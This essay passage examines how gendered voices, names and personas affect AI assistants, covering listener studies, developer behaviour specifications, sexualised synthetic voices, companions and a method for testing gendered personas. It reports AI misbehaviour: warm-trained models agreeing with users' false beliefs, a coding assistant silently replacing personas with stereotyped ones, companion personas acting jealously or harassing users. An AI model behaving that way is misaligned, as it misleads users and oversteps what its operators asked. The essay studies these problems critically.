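*Hearing Ambiguity* included no clearly male or female voices, so it can't show whether non-binary people disliked the ambiguity or artificial voices in general. Researchers have rarely asked non-binary people about either. Only one of the 22 papers on particular groups of users in Seymour and colleagues' review concerned trans or non-binary people.

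The need for more voices is clearest for people who use a synthetic voice as their own. Hope and Székely (2025) surveyed non-binary people who speak through speech-generating devices, and write that the available voices largely reproduce the speech patterns of men and women who aren't transgender, and often can't be customised enough. For these people, an ambiguous voice is a way to express who they are, and whether the average listener trusts it mostly doesn't matter.

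### Neutral faces

A study of faces suggests that some non-binary people's dislike isn't about ambiguity. In *The design of neutrality*, Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) showed 120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people nine computer-generated faces, which they described as prototypes for a virtual assistant. Three faces looked masculine, three feminine and three neutral.

The gender of the face had no significant effect on how likeable, capable or caring it seemed, or on how willing people were to interact with it. Non-binary participants gave all the faces lower ratings. Their willingness to interact averaged 2.77 out of 7, compared with 4.20 for women and 4.52 for men, and they did not significantly prefer the neutral faces. If non-binary people would also rate any artificial voice lower, that could explain the result in *Hearing Ambiguity*.

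The faces had no hair, make-up or clothes to suggest a gender, so the differences may have been too subtle to bring stereotypes to mind. Reina and colleagues recommend a more diverse range of avatars in place of neutral ones. Their results don't really favour either approach, since the masculine and feminine faces did no better than the neutral ones.

A company can also avoid faces by using an abstract icon, such as a coloured circle, but speech has no real equivalent. If the bank in the earlier example replaced Clara's portrait with a circle, customers would have no face to judge, but any voice that read their balance aloud would still have a pitch.

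### Whether weaker gender cues are enough

De Cet, Obaid and Torre accept that designers can't remove gender from a voice, but argue that designers should make it less prominent. Two experiments in *Hearing Ambiguity* support this argument. In one, an ambiguous voice made people less likely to gender a robot, even when the robot had stereotypically masculine or feminine attributes. In the other, people sketched the robot they imagined, and those who heard an ambiguous voice were less likely to give their sketch a gender.

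There is less evidence that this also weakens stereotypes. In the 2022 Dresden paper, listeners rated each voice on stereotypically feminine traits, such as empathy. The male voice averaged 2.05 out of 5, the ambiguous one 2.28 and the female one 2.47. This order is consistent with weaker stereotyping, but in the standard analysis the ambiguous voice did not differ significantly from either of the others. *Breaking the Binary* also describes a study in which people didn't associate an ambiguous voice with being delicate or sensitive, but they didn't associate a high-pitched feminine voice with those traits either.

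An ambiguous voice would help most if each listener heard no gender in it, because then nobody would get used to giving orders to a woman. If some listeners heard a woman and others a man, fewer people would get used to it than with a clearly female voice, but those who heard a woman would still hear one every day, as they would if the company assigned male and female voices at random.

If context determines which gender people hear, an ambiguous voice could even make stereotyping worse. A user might hear a woman when the assistant gives advice on a crying baby and a man when it explains a mortgage, so that every conversation fits the stereotype. The Dresden results neither establish this nor rule it out. Their listeners heard the voice for only about 30 seconds, while someone who uses it for a year may settle on "he" or "she" in the first week.

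## What gender choices mean for a model's character

Giving a language model a woman's name may change how it behaves as well as how people perceive it, because the name becomes part of the text from which the model produces its replies. Few researchers have measured how large this effect is. The clearest danger is that a company following the stereotype of women as warm will train its female assistant to be warmer, which can make it less accurate and more inclined to agree with people.

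### Where gender enters a language model

Siri answered an insult with "I'd blush if I could", a line somebody at Apple had written. Apple could have switched Siri to a man's voice without changing the script.

A language model has no script. Its developer trains it to predict text, then trains it further to behave in certain ways. A business that builds a product on the model adds written instructions, and the model processes these along with each customer's messages. A gender cue can enter at several points:

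| Where the cue enters | Example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Speech added to finished text | Software reads the reply aloud in a woman's voice | How the customer hears the words |
| The business's instructions | "You are Clara, a woman who works for the bank" | Potentially the wording and content of any reply |
| The developer's training | The developer rewards a warm, feminine manner | Replies under every name, including Marcus |

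A voice that only reads out a model's finished text can still affect a conversation by changing what people say to the assistant. If customers make more sexual remarks to an assistant called Clara than to one called Marcus, the model has different messages to answer. Some newer systems generate speech directly, so changing the voice may also change the wording.

One model can serve thousands of businesses, each with its own persona. A trait from training may therefore appear in products whose designers never asked for it.

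### What developers have written down

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. Anthropic released a new "constitution" for Claude in January 2026. Claude uses the document's principles to critique and revise its own responses during training (Fortune, 2026), so the document helps form the model's character as well as describing it to the public.

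In that constitution, Anthropic calls Claude "it", but acknowledges that this may be the wrong choice and that the pronoun may change in future. A business may give Claude a different name and personality, but Claude still shouldn't deny being an AI to somebody who sincerely wants to know. Anthropic also wants Claude's values to stay the same under any persona, as a good actor's do in any role. The written policy therefore permits both Clara and Marcus, and Anthropic expects them to have the same character.

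OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither businesses nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. Tone and style are the weakest defaults, because context alone can change them. For example, in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults that only an explicit instruction can change, because OpenAI doesn't want them to "quietly drift based on vibes".

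The rule covers gender fairly well, although OpenAI wasn't discussing gender there. Naming an assistant Clara doesn't instruct the model to be less accurate, so if Clara goes along with more of the customers' mistakes than Marcus does, the model is departing from the Spec, even if nobody at the bank intended it. The rule gives less protection when a business explicitly asks for a slanted answer.

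OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also dropped most of its rules on style and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". UNESCO worried that people were learning to associate "assistant" with "woman", so the new name is a slight improvement, though few customers will read the Spec.

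The loss of the style rules may matter more, because manner is a gender cue and outsiders now have less published guidance to compare a persona's manner with. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the distinction between tone and truthfulness has probably survived.

These documents show what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully match the Spec. Training can accidentally teach unwanted behaviour, and a model that gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons may behave differently in new situations. OpenAI also says the Spec covers the model, not the whole product. The voice menu is part of the product, so a company could follow all its rules for the model and still make the default voice female.

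### The voice-toggle problem

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) describes a team that was building an AI facilitator for live and hybrid events and chose a male persona with a synthetic male voice. A faculty member later asked whether the team could offer a female voice too.

If two agents behave identically and differ only in the gender of their voices, anyone choosing between them is mostly choosing which gender they want to hear in that role. Brennan and Cheong warn that this could turn "a design decision into a referendum on gender".

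One proposal was to give the second agent a distinct personality, so that people could choose between the agents based on behaviour. The team then has to decide how the male and female agents will differ. If they make the female one warmer, more deferential or more accommodating, a stereotype that used to affect only its voice now also affects its behaviour.

The objection to a simple switch between a male and a female voice is weaker when people choose for themselves than when they choose for an audience. Someone choosing for themselves may find one voice easier to listen to, and the experiments on persuasion suggest that they will find its arguments about as convincing either way. An event organiser may assume that a man should chair the discussion while a woman looks after the speakers. A longer menu would help in both cases, because the voices would also differ in accent, pace and age.

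Assistants that behave identically may not seem to have the same personality, either. In the experiment by Hackney and colleagues, listeners heard the difference in extroversion more reliably between the women than between the men, even though the men's scores were further apart (1 and 7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.35 and 7 for the women). A company that picks a lively actor therefore can't be sure that customers will hear the assistant that way.

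A third option for companies, between Brennan and Cheong's two, is to let customers choose an assistant's manner and voice separately, as Amazon does with Alexa+. Somebody who wants a blunt assistant can then have one that sounds like a woman. Many customers may still combine manner and voice in stereotypical ways, but the company wouldn't have made that decision for them unless it preselected the gentle manner whenever someone picked a female voice.

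### Whether a persona changes the advice

Telling a model to seem feminine changes its style, as it did in *A Cracked Mirror* even though the models had no examples to copy. A company can therefore get a stereotype without asking for one, because the model fills in what "feminine" means from its training.

Customers have more reason to care if an assistant's gender also changes its advice. Brennan and Cheong distinguish an agent's style (how it sounds) from its stance, which includes what it recommends, when it disagrees and what it refuses. The most direct evidence they cite on gender and stance is a 2024 study by Levy and colleagues of how language models judge relationship conflicts. In that study, assigning a model a gender could shift its judgments even when its core outputs stayed the same. The models tested are now more than two years old.

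Brennan and Cheong's own tests covered personas in general. They built seventeen personas on one model, with the same tools and memory, so that only the written descriptions differed. They gave each persona the same 15 prompts, on subjects from problem solving to emotional support. All seventeen correctly answered the questions with verifiable answers, such as one about the Great Wall of China.

The personas differed more in what they added. When asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only the persona described as an advanced physics student mentioned that computers using floating-point arithmetic get a slightly different result. Brennan and Cheong also compared a sceptical persona with a warm, earnest one. When a user wanted to give honest feedback on a friend's weak novel, both recommended starting with what worked and making specific suggestions.

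Another user had a co-worker who kept taking credit for the user's work. Both personas suggested a calm, direct conversation, in nearly the same words. Only the sceptical one advised documenting the evidence, working out whether the co-worker was careless or malicious, and going to a manager if necessary.

Brennan and Cheong see the main advice here as the same, with minor differences. That is fair, but those differences can matter a good deal to someone who ends up in a dispute and has kept no records. Neither persona was meant to represent a gender. But if a company gave the earnest description to its female assistant and the sceptical one to its male assistant, people who preferred a woman's voice would get advice that protected them less, without knowing it.

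These comparisons are only illustrations. Each persona answered each prompt once, and a language model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Each persona also received all 15 prompts in a single conversation, so earlier answers could influence later ones. The sceptical persona's replies even identified the exercise as a test and complained about a "lightning round" of scenarios.

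### Warmth and accuracy

The evidence on warmth is stronger. Brennan and Cheong cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A 2025 preprint of that work tested five models and found that the warmer versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. The warmer versions were especially likely to accept a false belief when the user sounded sad, but they scored as well as the originals on standard benchmarks.

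Given those benchmark results, the question about the Great Wall isn't very reassuring. A warm model can answer a factual question correctly and still fail to correct a user who gets the same fact wrong. Suppose a distressed customer tells Clara that missing one loan payment won't matter. Clara may agree, even though it would have given the right answer if the same customer had calmly asked about the bank's rules.

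Brennan and Cheong suggest that describing a persona in the instructions may be safer than training the model to be warm, at least for factual questions. This is plausible because the instructions leave the model's training untouched. Their evidence is a handful of easy questions, none from someone who was upset and wanted a particular answer. Flattery can also do harm quickly. They cite research by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic replies shifted people's judgment after one interaction.

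A female persona could become less reliable if the company or the model makes it warmer and the warmth then makes it more agreeable. Some evidence supports each of these steps. Brennan and Cheong explain how to test the whole sequence by changing only the gender cue and comparing the replies, but they report no results from such a test.

It is also uncertain how a persona changes over a long conversation. Brennan and Cheong cite work by Lu and colleagues on the "assistant axis", a measure of how far a model has moved from its default persona. They cite it in one passage as finding that models drift back towards the default, and in another as finding that they drift away from it. Clara and Marcus might become more alike over an hour, or one of them might start behaving in ways that never appear in the first few minutes.

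A persona can change before anyone uses it. Brennan and Cheong also built a research tool with six personas for searching an archive, and later moved it to a different development environment. After the move, three unfamiliar personas, apparently invented by an AI coding assistant, had replaced three of the originals. Several of the new personas had ethnically coded names and stereotyped jobs, including an East Asian name for a technology critic. A coding assistant could just as easily introduce gender stereotypes, such as by making a receptionist a woman and a financial adviser a man.

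### Sexualised voices

Some companies sell femininity as a product, though it is usually incidental to an office assistant's job. Ross and colleagues tested six flirtatious voices from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech. Three were female, including "The Parisian temptress", and three were male, including "The velvet rogue". The 120 listeners, all living in the United States or Canada, heard each voice read a flirtatious script and a neutral passage that speech researchers often use. For each clip, they chose three adjectives from a list of 36.

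This is the share of the chosen adjectives that the researchers classed as sexualised:

| | Flirtatious script | Neutral passage |
|---|---|---|
| Female voices | 57% | 36% |
| Male voices | 46% | 18% |

Changing the script made a larger difference to the male voices. With the neutral passage, listeners mostly heard two of the three men as confident, serious and intense, while two of the three women still sounded seductive and sensual. The gap between the sexes grew from 11 percentage points to 18. Even if a model had the same character with both voices, people would still be more likely to hear the female voice as seductive.

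ElevenLabs generates these voices from written descriptions, which help to explain the difference. All three female descriptions included the word "breathy". The flirtatious male voices averaged 70 hertz, much deeper than the 111 hertz of the study's ordinary male voices, whereas the flirtatious and ordinary female voices had almost the same pitch. Listeners may hear a very deep voice as serious when the words are neutral, but breathiness and sighs suggest flirtation whatever the words are.

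The word list probably exaggerates how much more submissive the female voices seemed than the male ones. Ross and colleagues counted "awkward" and "anxious" as submissive, so a listener who thought a voice was flirting badly could add to its submissiveness score. They also counted "exotic" as sexualised, though a French accent alone might prompt that word. There were three flirtatious voices of each gender, so one odd voice could affect the averages a good deal.

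Listeners' reactions depended partly on whom they were attracted to. The 25 men attracted only to women used more sexualised adjectives and fewer negative ones for the flirtatious female voices than other listeners did. One of the other listeners heard "a teenage boy's idea of what sounds sexy". The 25 men may be closer to ElevenLabs' intended customers. If so, a company could please its buyers with voices that many other people dislike.

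### Companions and adult choice

The argument for allowing such personas is that adults can decide what they enjoy. People already buy erotic novels and films, and a flirtatious machine involves no human partner the user could mistreat. Ross and colleagues, who are critical of the voices they tested, acknowledge that new technologies can support women's sexual empowerment and let queer and trans people experiment with sexuality and gender. Banning these personas because of how users might later treat women would also mean relying on stereotype spillover, for which there is hardly any evidence.

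In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI similarly aimed to give users as much freedom to customise the assistant as safety allowed.

The argument that adults should be free to choose is a weaker defence of the products now on sale. Ross and colleagues found that ElevenLabs offered equal numbers of male and female voices in its flirtatious categories, but came across only one gender-neutral voice, an ageless being called "The abyssal echo". People who don't want a breathy, seductive woman or a deep-voiced gentleman have little to choose from. Anyone who defends these products this way should want a much wider range.

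Listeners may not have chosen the voice, either. ElevenLabs markets its voices to makers of games and films, whose audiences hear whatever the studio picked. Ross and colleagues also doubt that any woman controls or profits from these performances, as a woman working on a phone-sex line might. A defender could answer that the software spares people an unpleasant job, but it can also take work from voice actors.

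Companions raise a further problem because they hold conversations and respond to the user's feelings. In July 2025, users published what they said were instructions for xAI's companion Ani to behave like an extremely jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship. An adult might enjoy that as a game, but a companion that sulks whenever the user mentions going out with friends could make a lonely person lonelier. A jealous boyfriend persona could do the same.

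Choosing a companion also isn't consent to everything it might do. Users who asked for a friend haven't asked for sexual advances, and even those who asked for flirtation can want it to stop. Ross and colleagues cite a 2025 study of users' reactions to sexual harassment by a companion chatbot.

The company's incentives matter here as much as the persona's gender. OpenAI has committed not to optimise its models' responses for revenue, or for time in the product that doesn't benefit the user. A company whose business depends on users' attachment to a companion will find such a promise harder to keep, because it might lose customers if the companion encouraged them to see their friends.

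Arguments based on adults' freedom to choose don't apply to children. OpenAI treats its safeguards for users under 18 as hard rules, so a persona can't override them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified its principles on relational interactions with teenagers in August 2026.

### Testing Clara against Marcus

A developer can check whether a gendered persona has changed a model's character without recruiting participants. The bank in the earlier example would start by separating the persona, including its name and pronouns, from the instructions the assistant must follow under any name, such as disclosing fees. Brennan and Cheong divided their archive personas similarly, with one part for voice and manner and another for what the persona should look for.

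The bank would then ask Clara and Marcus the same questions, with only the name and pronouns changed, starting a new conversation each time. It should also run Clara twice and compare the two sets of replies, because a language model's replies vary from one run to the next. The bank needs to know how much they vary before it attributes a difference between Clara and Marcus to gender.

Suppose each persona discloses a fee in about 95% of conversations. If p is that rate and n is the number of conversations per persona, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is:

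margin ≈ 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 conversations each, the margin is about 8.5 percentage points, so the bank could easily miss a gap that affects thousands of customers. With 1,000 each, it falls to about 1.9 points. The bank should decide beforehand how large a gap it will tolerate. The conversations also need to cover many different situations, because asking one question a thousand times would give a precise answer about that question alone.

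Brennan and Cheong score replies on five scales, such as collaborative versus authoritative, across six kinds of situation. If the bank compared Clara and Marcus on every scale in every situation, it would make 30 comparisons, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. The bank should retest any significant differences with new questions before changing anything.

Calm questions aren't enough, given what Ibrahim and colleagues found about sad users. Brennan and Cheong recommend testing each scenario with and without social pressure, such as flattery, distress or a user who disputes a correct answer. These invented figures show how often each persona accepts a customer's false belief about a loan:

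| | Calm customer | Distressed customer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 4% | 14% | 10 points |
| Marcus | 4% | 7% | 3 points |

A bank that tested only calm customers would conclude that the two were equally reliable. If the bank uses another language model to grade the replies, it should remove the names and pronouns first, since gender stereotypes may also bias the grades.

The bank does need human listeners to learn how customers perceive the personas. It could play them both voices reading the same neutral text and ask how masculine, feminine, warm and competent each one sounds. If listeners find Clara submissive or seductive, as many found the ElevenLabs voices, the remedy is a different voice. Making the model sterner to compensate would give Clara a different character from Marcus.

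Tone can still vary between personas and situations. Brennan and Cheong point out that a warm agent should respond differently to a grieving user than to one planning a trip. Clara might offer longer condolences than Marcus, but both should explain the same steps for closing a dead relative's account. Both should also admit to being an AI, refuse the same requests and respond to sexual remarks in the same way. A companion company can likewise check whether its girlfriend and boyfriend personas both stop flirting when the user asks.

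The bank would have to repeat all this whenever its supplier updates the model, and check that the instructions in use are still the ones it approved. It also needs a minimum standard, because Clara and Marcus would pass every comparison between them if both hid the fee from four customers in ten.
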